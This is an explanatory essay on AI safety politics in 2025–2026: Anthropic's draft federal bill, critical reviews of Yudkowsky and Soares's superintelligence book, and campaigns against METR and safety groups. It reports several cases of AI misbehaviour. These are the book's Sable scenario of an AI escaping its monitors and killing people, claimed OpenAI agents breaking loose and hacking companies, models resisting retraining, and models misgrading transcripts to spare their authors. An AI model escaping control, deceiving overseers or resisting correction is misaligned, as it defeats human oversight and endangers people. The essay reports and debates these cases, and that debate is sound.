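Hashim did find improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including better security requirements and provisions on automated AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended other parts of the draft. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces this defense and replies to each point. Cimino said the draft translated some of Anthropic's policy ideas into legal language and left out others, such as Amodei's proposals on pacing. He compared officials'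 power to block a model with emergency orders against unsafe workplaces and chemicals, and wanted courts to guard against its abuse. Mowshowitz replied that those dangers are ordinary but a mistake with frontier AI may be irreversible, so officials should be able to block a model first and argue about it afterward.

Cimino also said that Anthropic had taken its threshold for harm from California law. The numbers do come from California's SB 53, but that law uses them to define the risks a company must plan for, including disasters that may never happen. Anthropic's draft would have required the government to prove that such a disaster was imminent before acting. If an AI system hid its intentions, the government might not have that proof until it was too late.

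Anthropic promised to revise the preemption language in its draft bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). By then the argument no longer divided pause advocates from governance groups. Calvin, Bullock and AVERI's policy director, who had all welcomed the FRONTIER Act, were among the draft's sharpest critics. Arnold made a similar complaint when he joined the November protest.

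### Amodei's promises in December

Bullock later wrote that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about legislation but that people now had to judge the company by its actions. Amodei replied in a December post. According to 华尔街见闻, he took responsibility for the October draft and agreed that it had looked too much like a finished bill and that its preemption was too broad. He said he had never read it because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. He contrasted it with Anthropic's work in the states, saying the company was promoting bills stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and had helped pass the country's strongest law in Illinois.

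The explanation is believable but not very reassuring. Congressional staff had no way to know that Anthropic's chief executive hadn't read the text, and they could have used it as a starting point for negotiations.

Amodei's commitments about the future are easier to check. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), which includes a Chinese translation of the post, lists five measures that he says Anthropic will support:

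- internal risk assessments
- compulsory testing and audits
- evaluators with access like that of employees
- waiting periods to slow recursive self-improvement
- a power to delay or block models that pose serious safety risks

He also wants federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. The FRONTIER Act would override the same three state laws as Anthropic's draft, so Amodei's position implies that Anthropic should now ask for changes to that bill as well. If Anthropic supports the bill without asking for changes, Bullock will have been right to wait.

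### Do weak laws lead to stronger ones?

Governance groups see a law like SB 53 as a first step. Events since 2025 partly support this view, because Illinois and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act both went further, and no legislature has treated transparency as enough. But AI also became much more alarming in 2026. Hashim attributes the change in politics to that summer's incidents with rogue AI systems and to warnings from companies' employees. Legislators might have proposed audits after those events even if California had not passed SB 53.

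Pause advocates fear that a weak law uses up the political will for a strong one. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act seems to have done so, and both left legislators free to return with something stricter. The fear is much more reasonable when a weak federal law preempts state laws, because only Congress could then strengthen the rules, and Congress has not yet passed any of the major bills described here. LawAI, AVERI and the pause advocates therefore all have good reason to want a federal law that states can improve on.

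| Proposal | Sponsors | Positions among safety advocates | Anthropic | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Wiener | FLI, Encode and the Center for AI Policy in favor | Sought amendments, then cautiously favorable | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Wiener | Encode in favor | Endorsed | Law, September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Bores, Gounardes | Encode in favor | Criticized the early version, welcomed the final one | Law, December 2025, after amendments |
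| Ten-year ban on state AI laws | Cruz, House Republicans | FLI, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation against | Against | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Data-center moratorium | Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez | ControlAI against domestic data-center bans; Leicht against | Amodei would slow down if other countries did | Not passed |
| Great American AI Act draft | Obernolte, Trahan | LawAI against it as written | Circulated its own draft later | Sponsors reworked its frontier AI rules |
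| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Franklin, Trahan | LawAI, Encode, AVERI and Leicht welcomed it | Wants federal rules to be mainly a minimum | Not passed |
| Superintelligence ban | Sanders, Casar | Alliance for Secure AI praised its aims but wanted a more measured approach | Amodei rejects a halt | Not passed |
| Anthropic's draft | None | Encode, LawAI and AVERI critical | Promised to revise it | Not introduced |

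## How did AI safety researchers receive "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, calls for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Some of its most detailed criticism came from people who also fear an AI catastrophe. Most of these critics agreed that building superintelligence soon would be reckless, but they doubted that it would certainly kill everyone or that only a global halt could help.

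### The argument

The book went on sale on 16 September 2025. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares described it as about 60,000 words for a broad audience. The claim in the title is conditional on someone building superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques". Kraus (2025) sets out the steps behind this claim in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for Lawfare.

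Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Engineers set up billions of numbers, and a fairly simple algorithm adjusts them over months of training until the model performs well. Nobody can read the finished numbers and work out how the model will behave.

Training a system to succeed also makes it act as if it wants things. A chess engine protects its queen because that helps it win, and in that sense it "wants" to win. Companies are now training AI agents to pursue goals in the wider world because such agents are useful.

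These wants will not match what the developers trained for. Evolution favored humans who survived and reproduced, yet humans invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners. An AI trained to be helpful could likewise end up with strange goals that make it act helpfully only until it has more options. Even if the AI hated no one, Yudkowsky and Soares think hardly any strange goal would be best served by keeping people alive, especially people who might switch it off.

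*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligence would win any conflict with humanity, and compares humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. Three chapters tell the story of Sable, an AI that steals a copy of itself from its developer, Galvanic, and releases a virus that causes cancers, which people then need AI to cure. Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict this plot, and expect a real superintelligence to use methods nobody has thought of.

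Finally, humanity gets only one try. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would survive to learn from this one.

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence. Under their proposed treaty, an international authority would monitor anyone who owns more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024. Eight of these chips cost over $200,000 together, and companies use tens of thousands of them to train a leading model. Publishing research on more efficient AI techniques would be illegal, and countries would enforce the treaty by bombing data centers if necessary. People could keep using today's AI. At a minimum, Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to prepare to halt development later, which is close to what many governance groups already support.

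### What the reviewers disputed

Kendiukhov (2025), in *The statement "IABIED" is true*, complained that critics were conflating three questions that a person can answer differently: whether the book's arguments are sound, whether its title is true, and whether its proposed policy is right.

Reviewers who shared the book's fears still disagreed about its quality. Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *Book Review*, accepted much of the message but found the prose torturous and smug. Hashim also noted that the book spent five pages on nuclear reactors but did not properly explain some basic AI terms. The journalist Kelsey Piper called it a very important book but not a very good one, and complained in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* that readers had to reconstruct half its argument. Collier's review for Asterisk magazine, *More Was Possible*, recommended Yudkowsky's old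 blog posts instead.

Others liked the book better. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research and used to work with Yudkowsky and Soares, wrote in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* that its first two parts were the best explanation of the danger for a general audience, but he would tell people to skip the third, which contains the remedy. Zvi Mowshowitz called the book excellent in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*. The philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, praised Yudkowsky and Soares for saying plainly what they believe, but said in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that he had expected stronger arguments.

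The table gives their answers to the other two questions.

| Reviewer | Is the title true? | Is a worldwide halt the right remedy? |
|---|---|---|
| Collier | Not shown, though the risk is unacceptably high | Only if one shares MIRI's particular assumptions |
| Hashim | Not fully justified | Companies must stop at some point, but the book doesn't justify these measures |
| Kraus | Unproven, and so is the opposite | Less drastic measures could also help |
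| MacAskill | No; the risk of an AI takeover is perhaps 1–40% | No; pursue many smaller measures at once |
| Mowshowitz | Probably | Doesn't endorse it, but thinks people who believe in it should ask for it |
| Piper | Perhaps | Nobody should be building superintelligence, but a ban seems unlikely |
| Shlegeris | Plausible for today's methods in today's world | No; incremental measures are more promising |

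None of the seven thought the danger was imaginary. Only Mowshowitz came close to accepting the title's claim, and he wanted to add "probably" to it.

### Would gradual progress let researchers correct their methods?

Clara Collier mainly objected that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on a sudden leap in AI's abilities, an assumption they barely defend. Most safety researchers expect future systems to resemble present ones closely enough for today's work to apply to them. If progress is continuous, Collier argued, developers will have more than one chance. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would go from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, but it has already spent years between the two.

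Max Harms of MIRI replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the book's argument does not depend on a sudden leap in AI capabilities. He pointed out that Sable, the AI in the book's scenario, was deliberately written so that it can't improve itself much until after humanity has lost power. Harms compared superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth, which engineers would have only one chance to deflect, even with everything they have learned about spaceflight. Controlling weaker AI systems is useful practice, he argued, but it differs from controlling one that could take over the world.

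Collier then conceded that her term for the leap was too extreme, but kept her objection. In the book's scenario, Galvanic's engineers let Sable think for sixteen hours one night, and by morning it has a workable plan to escape. She also argued that no fixed level of intelligence is enough to take over the world, because success depends on who is resisting. AI systems might outperform human experts for a long time and still lose to people helped by other AI systems.

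A defender of the book pointed out that Collier had made some mistakes about the story. Galvanic's engineers, not Sable, had introduced the non-verbal format in which Sable reasons, and the book mentions that real models in 2024 had already considered how to avoid retraining. But another reader noted that Sable does develop a new way of thinking that its monitors can't follow. The story therefore includes the kind of jump Collier described.

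Shlegeris made a similar objection more precisely. He was sympathetic to the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone if someone built it with today's techniques in a world like today's. But he argued that by the time anyone can build it, researchers will probably have worked for years with much stronger AI than today's and seen it misbehave. To defend the broader claim in the book's title, Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that none of this would make enough difference, and he thought they had said almost nothing about that.

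In their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI researchers can test safely is in a different situation from one that could kill everyone, so relying on earlier methods is like testing a Mars probe only on Earth. They also doubt that AI could do the alignment research for us, because an AI clever enough to solve the problem would be too dangerous to trust, and people couldn't tell its good solutions from its bad ones. Kraus replied that they never explain why there should be such a sharp divide between safe and deadly systems.

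Harms is right that a fatal mistake allows no second try, however slowly AI improves. But the chance that the first try fails depends on how much researchers can learn beforehand from weaker systems. Gradual progress is therefore a good reason to doubt that doom is nearly certain, though it isn't a good reason to feel safe.

Events in 2026 gave both sides some support. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that OpenAI's agents began breaking loose in May and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI admitted only part of this, and not until the end of July. Collier and Shlegeris had expected early warnings like these, which people could study because nobody had died. Kraus had found it implausible that nobody in the Sable story suspects an AI, and in reality the public knew within weeks. But Harms had predicted that developers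 would see warning signs and carry on. The companies endorsed a slower pace in September, but none of them stopped.

### Does the comparison with evolution mislead?

MacAskill thought evolution was a fine analogy for explaining to a beginner why trained systems don't always do what their trainers wanted, but a bad guide to how hard alignment is. He argued that evolution was not trying to produce anything, whereas developers can watch a model in many situations, including ones designed to bring out its worst behavior. They can also look inside it, at least partially, and train away a desire for power. Kraus added that no engineer could pause evolution to check its progress.

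Defenders answered that critics were asking too much of the analogy, which supports the claim that the link between training and the resulting preferences is complicated. The book adds that some problems will stay hidden until an AI has reflected on its goals or built other AIs, when it may be too late to fix them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if every problem showed up early and had an easy fix, their warning would only be about what happens if "any fool" builds superintelligence.

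The defenders have another argument that MacAskill's list doesn't fully answer. Humans began to defeat evolution's "purpose" once technology gave them many more options. An AI that could overthrow its makers would also have new options. Developers can't realistically test what it would do with them, because giving it a real opportunity to seize power would be unsafe and a clever model would probably recognize a fake one.

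Still, the possibility of hidden preferences doesn't show that they would be deadly. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the EA Forum, objected that the book gives only a few vague examples to support its claim that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Piper noted that models already do some things reliably, such as adding two and two, and remained as unsure as before whether developers could shape what an AI wants well enough.

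Collier thought that growing AI from human writing might make it less alien. The book's example of strange behavior is Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage, but jealousy is a very human fault, and developers have since made such outbursts rare. She also pointed out that Yudkowsky had already concluded in 2006 that AI would have alien values, when he expected programmers to design it by hand. If he would reach the same conclusion either way, the fact that AI is grown adds little to the argument. He could reply that the danger lies in superintelligence itself, but then more of the book should have been about that.

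### How certain can anyone be?

Yudkowsky once told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill him. Collier said she would have agreed with a book called *If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die*. She objected to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* because it tries to prove that no current plan can work.

Kendiukhov defended the book's title by arguing that it could be true even if more than 95% of the book's specific arguments were wrong. He reasoned that to survive, people would have to solve many hard, independent problems at once, under severe time pressure. As a hypothetical example, if there are ten such problems and people have a 70% chance of solving each, their chance of solving all ten is about 3% (0.7^10).

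The result depends heavily on the problems being independent. If one breakthrough, or a trustworthy AI research assistant, would solve all ten together, the chance stays at 70%. Shlegeris and MacAskill have a reason to reject Kendiukhov's arithmetic because they expect AI to help with much of the work, while Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI research assistant would be untrustworthy, which is a reason to accept it. Neither side has the evidence to settle the disagreement, so a figure like 99.5% is hard to justify.

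Mowshowitz also found the authors' confidence extreme, but thought a 98% chance of everyone dying was much less absurd than a 2% chance. MacAskill gave a range of 1–10% on a podcast, so some reviewers disagree with one another about as sharply as they do with the book.

### Does the remedy follow from the danger?

Yudkowsky's view is that extraordinary precautions can be justified without certainty of disaster. Piper explains this with a plane that has an even chance of crashing, which any sensible person would ground before asking engineers to investigate. Kendiukhov accordingly asked critics why rejecting the book's arguments should lead them to reject the policy it proposes.

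MacAskill thinks there are many easy ways to reduce the risk, both technical and political, and that people should pursue most of them. In his view, a campaign for a decades-long ban could distract from these or persuade people that the cause is hopeless. It could also concentrate AI development in a few hands, making it easier for a small group of humans to seize power.

The choice between campaigning for a halt and pursuing smaller measures depends less on the size of the danger than on how much the smaller measures would help. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a campaign for a halt has a 5% chance of success and that a halt would remove all the risk. If the risk is 20% and smaller measures would halve it, they would reduce it by ten percentage points, while the campaign would reduce it by an average of only one. If the risk is 98% and smaller measures would barely reduce it, the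 campaign is clearly the better choice, with an average reduction of almost five points. Mowshowitz made this point in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* after another reviewer urged Yudkowsky and Soares to ask only for politically acceptable measures.

The cost of the chip limit is also in dispute. Collier wrote that mainstream AI safety organizations thought the limit impossible to implement and likely to "tank the global economy". Harms asked how it could, when few people own that much specialized hardware and everyone could keep using ChatGPT. This is a good reply about users, but it leaves out the investors and suppliers who have bet enormous sums on more powerful models. Hashim thought the book made its policy sound more shocking than necessary by talking about bombing data centers, since the threat of force implicitly backs all international agreements.

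MacAskill also gave a specific example, which the debate about credibility usually lacks. The year before, he had tried to persuade an anonymous potential donor who could have doubled all philanthropic spending on AI safety. This person took the danger seriously but thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, which they considered a dumb idea. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's earlier TIME article was a big factor. This is only one case, and its cause is uncertain, but the potential donation was very large.

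### How far apart are MacAskill and MIRI?

In a post, Rob Bensinger of MIRI took MacAskill's review to mean that governments should more or less sit back and let companies build superintelligence. MacAskill replied that he definitely disagreed with this. He wanted governments to be able to monitor computing power and to slow AI down in the future, and he called the current situation crazy.

Shlegeris told Bensinger that the summary was a ridiculous straw man. Bensinger admitted he had been overconfident, but still thought most readers of the review would have come away with a similar impression. After the correction, he believed MacAskill agreed with MIRI on what MIRI cared about most, including that the AI companies were irresponsible and that a halt might one day be necessary. Shlegeris replied that MIRI had chosen to publish a book making a much stronger claim and could hardly complain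 when reviewers responded to that claim.

There is still disagreement over whether to slow AI down now. MacAskill said he often changed his mind on the question, but was leaning toward thinking that faster was mildly better. One reason was a version of the "overhang" argument that Richard Ngo criticizes, and another was that society would start paying attention earlier. A person can support a slowdown in the future but oppose what MIRI wants now.

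### Do other researchers hide how worried they are?

Many effective altruists sound calmer than Yudkowsky does. They tend to say that nobody can tell whether superintelligence will kill everyone but that the chance is worryingly high. Yudkowsky thinks they put it this way largely because of what is acceptable to say in polite company.

Luke Muehlhauser replied that he and Yudkowsky differ mostly over how confident anyone can be about poorly understood technologies arriving in poorly understood circumstances. Muehlhauser's own pessimistic view is almost the same as Mowshowitz's version of the title, but he also gives weight to historical comparisons and other people's opinions, which makes him more agnostic.

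That is a reasonable way to think, but if the people whose opinions he consults are toning down their fears in public, he will be too optimistic even though he has hidden nothing himself.

Several reviewers gave detailed reasons for their lower estimates, which is the best evidence for Muehlhauser's explanation. Shlegeris used to make an argument much like the book's and changed his mind about how suddenly AI would improve. He also says publicly that AI companies are not on track to justify confidence in their systems' safety, which someone anxious to seem respectable would be unlikely to say.

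Yudkowsky's explanation seems to fit some other cases better. MacAskill accepted that his review had a "missing mood" because it left out how alarming he finds the situation. He didn't intend to mislead anyone, but readers learned much more about his disagreements with the book than about his fears. Some policy staff avoid the word "extinction" with officials because of how they choose to communicate, not because they weigh the evidence differently.

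Mowshowitz thought fears about credibility lay behind many attacks on the book. He was angriest with Zach Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism and sits on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Robinson had written that the evidence for imminent existential risk was "far from airtight" and that the book could blind people to other serious risks. Mowshowitz said he could no longer consider Robinson a meaningful voice on the trust for people worried about extinction. This was harsh, because Kraus and Collier had similar doubts about the evidence. But Robinson helps choose Anthropic's board, so he should expect people to ask whether that role affects what he says about the danger.

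The disagreement is also about tactics. In Piper's account, the more moderate researchers think extreme demands put people off. Yudkowsky thinks it sounds absurd to say that AI might end life on Earth and then ask companies to accept voluntary audits. He thinks the public would find a ban easier to support.

### Critics outside AI safety

Critics outside the field were more likely to reject the book's whole way of thinking. The best-known example is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work. They wrote that critics had told them their work would destroy the world, and objected that such predictions can't be tested. The three have a commercial interest in AI development continuing, though this doesn't make their objection wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares can point to smaller, testable predictions, such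 as AI systems getting around their safeguards, but no one would be alive to confirm the prediction that everyone will die.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, took a middle position in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, which he summed up as "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." He agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that governments should worry more. But he thought the story of Sable depended on so many unlikely events that the odds of them all happening were tiny. Mowshowitz replied that Sable tries several plans at once and expects some to fail, so its chances are much better than if it relied on a single chain of events.

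Another outside review, Changing Lanes' *Book Review*, argued that Yudkowsky and Soares never show that a capable AI must come to want anything. When the newsletter reposted the review in 2026, it acknowledged new evidence from Anthropic that might count against this argument. Researchers had asked models to grade transcripts. The models gave a good grade about 74% of the time when they learned that a bad grade would lead to "punishment" for the transcript's author, but only 3% of the time when a good grade would lead to punishment. They behaved as if they wanted to spare the author, even if that meant doing their job badly. This supports the claim that AI can develop wants of its own, but mercy is also a human motive, as Collier would expect of systems trained on human writing.

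### Sales and politicians

MIRI (2026) reported in its March newsletter that the book had reached eighth and then seventh place on the New York Times bestseller list, and that The New Yorker and The Guardian had named it one of the best books of 2025. Translations had appeared in Spanish, Italian and Bulgarian. These rankings don't show how many copies it sold or how many readers it persuaded.

The book's supporters were unusually varied. Yudkowsky and colleagues list praise from Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. Some endorsed the book without accepting the claim in its title. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, doubted that AI would cause extinction but thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. The Center for AI Safety put the book first among its recommendations in *Why “If Anyone Builds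 It, Everyone Dies” matters*.

Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy of the book at a congressional hearing in January 2026. In late February he cited it when announcing that he was working on a bill to keep AI under control. MIRI called this a positive sign, even though the bill was domestic and MIRI believes that only international coordination will be enough.

Sanders released a video of his meeting with Yudkowsky, Soares and the other researchers, and a two-minute extract went viral. Yudkowsky and Soares had clearly influenced him, but his data-center bill also cites similar warnings from other people.

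## Have opponents of AI regulation used these accusations?

In 2025 and 2026, some opponents of AI regulation attacked safety groups over their donors, friendships and ties to Anthropic, which pause advocates also complain about. But no clear case has come to light of an opponent quoting a pause advocate as evidence. Most seem to have relied on public records, and many wanted the opposite of what pause advocates want. Sanders's data-center bill, by contrast, did borrow warnings from people in the AI safety movement.

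### Sacks's accusation and OpenAI's subpoenas

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", made the best-known accusation in October 2025, in a reply on X to a post by Jack Clark of Anthropic (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, publicly defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

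Sacks and the pause advocates use "capture" differently. Sacks meant that Anthropic was getting governments to write rules that would favor it over smaller competitors, and he thought the company was causing too much regulation. Pause advocates mean that people who should be checking Anthropic have become too lenient with it, and they think the company is helping to prevent adequate regulation. Sacks also didn't need to get his version from them, since academics had told Politico in 2023 that licensing might protect the biggest companies. His point about startups was weak because SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed the month before, puts its main duties on the largest developers.

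OpenAI suspected that Elon Musk, who had sued to stop it from becoming a for-profit company, might secretly be behind the nonprofits that also objected. Field (2025) reports in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that in August 2025 a process server came to the door of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. The server brought subpoenas (legal orders to hand over documents) that demanded the name of every donor, with dates and amounts, and all the group's communications about OpenAI's governance. Johnston said he wouldn't have minded a question about Musk, and that his group had brought in less than $75,000 the year before.

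NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of it. They included FLI, which had called for a pause, and Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, so OpenAI evidently didn't distinguish between the two sides of the movement. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the subpoenas on X by saying that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case and that OpenAI was suspicious because several other groups had also opposed its restructuring (*Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*).

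It was reasonable to ask about Musk's money in a lawsuit against Musk, but OpenAI also asked Encode for its communications about SB 53 and another nonprofit for information about SB 1047. Neither bill had an obvious connection to the case. Encode's Nathan Calvin, whose account appears in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, said that Musk had no involvement with the group and that OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics. After seeing how much OpenAI was asking for, the judge said the court was reconsidering its permission to seek some of this evidence. Johnston avoided handing over everything, but every insurer he approached then refused to cover his group.

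The subpoenas and the capture charge share only the assumption that a critic's donors explain the criticism. The reasons Kwon gave for the subpoenas concerned Musk and the restructuring, and pause advocates' complaints about Open Philanthropy would have been of little use to him.

### The attacks on METR

A much closer match appeared in September 2026, two days after Amodei named METR as a possible evaluator. In a post on X, Bass (2026) announced an "audit" of Anthropic's finances and called for a congressional investigation. Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, held Anthropic shares that Bass valued at $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. According to Bass, these shares made up most of the foundation's portfolio, and the foundation funded most of the groups around METR. Bass concluded that METR could not risk harming Anthropic and was in effect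 "on Anthropic's payroll".

Holly Elmore makes almost the same inference about Open Philanthropy, and the growth in the shares makes it more serious than in 2023. But "payroll" is wrong, because METR has deliberately moved away from Open Philanthropy's money. METR does list pooled funds among its donors, which make it harder for outsiders to see whose money it has.

Bass's theory is also difficult to test because both reassuring and frightening reports would fit it. Bass claims that METR must protect Anthropic's share price, and that the same network must spread alarm because alarm advertises Anthropic's models. METR's November review of Anthropic's risk report was partly reassuring and partly critical, so Bass could cite either part as confirmation.

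Two days after Bass's post, Gyges (2026) made a better argument in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Gyges relied on METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works in a shared building with some of them. Gyges pointed out that under the rules for accountants, an auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited would have a conflict of interest. Gyges also thought METR had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Gyges thought that presenting METR as a real check looked like an attempt to evade oversight, and was not arguing for leaving Anthropic alone.

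Anthropic answered part of this in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced that METR had begun its embedded work. The company said evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially, and it had also brought in SecureBio and Accenture. But a rule about shares doesn't address friendships, and Anthropic still controlled what METR could publish from confidential material. Anthropic later redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the information could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them.

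The Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against what it sees as censorship, attacked METR on different grounds. In *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), it compares AI safety with the earlier effort to police disinformation on social media. It claims that safety groups produce alarming incidents, philanthropists pay journalists to cover them, and the resulting fear gives evaluators more power. It also says that people who invest in AI companies fund the institutions that assess those companies, which is nearly the same charge that pause advocates make.

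The foundation's other evidence against METR is much weaker. It objects that METR's chief executive has supported open borders and that METR works with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the federal government. Neither fact suggests that METR would favor Anthropic. The foundation mainly fears that evaluators will gain control over what AI systems can say, whereas pause advocates fear that evaluators will make dangerous companies look safe.

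Distrust of METR extended beyond activists. In the Axios report *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) found that few people really trusted the AI industry "or the safety advocates who come from inside the house". Many safety groups employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff and accept free use of the companies' models. Skeptics in the industry thought METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic would make it unacceptable to competitors. Some of the distrust was commercial, since executives who prefer cheaper open models feared new rules would strengthen the leading labs. A few well-connected people in Washington told Axios they were considering starting their own evaluation groups, so they would benefit if METR lost the work.

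### Who was behind the backlash?

Johnston, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed, tried to find out who was spreading these attacks. His analysis, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), appeared on 25 September 2026 in Model Republic, a publication linked to the Midas Project. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack and charted how often the accounts used each one. These lines of attack included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticizing METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

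Every type of accusation became much more common after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a series of posts that had more than 173 million views. Johnston attributed much of the increase to overlapping accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and political groups working for the industry. He named the advocacy groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this advocacy, and the *All-In* podcast. He also found frequent critics with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who think warnings of catastrophe are industry hype.

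Johnston conceded that many well-funded groups were also trying to warn the public about AI, and that any powerful interest group deserves skepticism. He thought the accusation of running a paid influence campaign fit the accusers just as well as their targets. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* makes a more specific concession, criticizing safety-side political committees for hiding donors behind a nonprofit.

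Johnston's analysis is good evidence that people with industry ties were prominent in the backlash, but weaker evidence that they organized it. A resignation seen that widely would have drawn a surge of criticism even if nobody had organized one. His search also started from accounts already making the attacks, so it can't show how common industry ties are among critics in general. Johnston also had his own quarrel with OpenAI, whose president is connected to one of the industry's political groups.

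Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* later found stronger signs of organization. It followed shortened links that all passed through one tracking address, and traced that address to a marketing firm called Urban Legend. It concluded that more than 80 influencers had probably been taking money to promote articles favorable to the AI industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Urban Legend declined to comment. The most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI were "woke" and that the United States should sell chips to China, so these campaigns seem to have borrowed very little from pause advocates.

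Critics of the safety movement have used reasoning like Johnston's against it. In *INVESTIGATION*, published in the Stanford Review, Wang (2026) used donation records, career histories and forum accounts to argue that effective altruists planned a campaign to slow AI down. One of Wang's main subjects is Page Hedley, who helps run Guidelight, a nonprofit that supported a July 2026 letter in which 1,300 AI company employees asked for a slower pace. Wang notes that Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from a fund backed by FTX's founder. But Hedley worked at Longview from 2024 to 2025, after FTX's collapse in 2022. Wang shows convincingly that many of these people know one another, but not that they planned the crisis or its coverage.

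Coxon faced a similar accusation. The AI researcher Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, thought Coxon's fears were sincere but described the resignation as part of an orchestrated media strategy. Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said that a public relations firm was booking the interviews, although Coxon had denied working with outside organizations. If the sources were right, Coxon's denial was misleading, but professional help with interviews has no bearing on whether the warning was true.

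### Is AI safety a corporate plot?

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), the writer Scott Alexander responds to three claims about why AI companies warn of extinction: to advertise how powerful their products are, to distract people from present harms, and to obtain regulations that shut out competitors. Alexander calls all three "clearly false" and gives three reasons.

Experts outside AI companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 10% or higher. Others risked money to speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

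Alexander also argues that company leaders had these fears before they had companies to promote. Amodei debated the danger with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, while at OpenAI, Amodei hired Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI labs to prevent an arms race. Wang sees Hedley's connections as a sign of a coordinated campaign, while Alexander sees this episode as a sign of sincerity. Both could be partly right, since people who have shared a fear for a decade usually know one another.

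Alexander's last reason is that, as corporate plots, these would be incredibly dumb.

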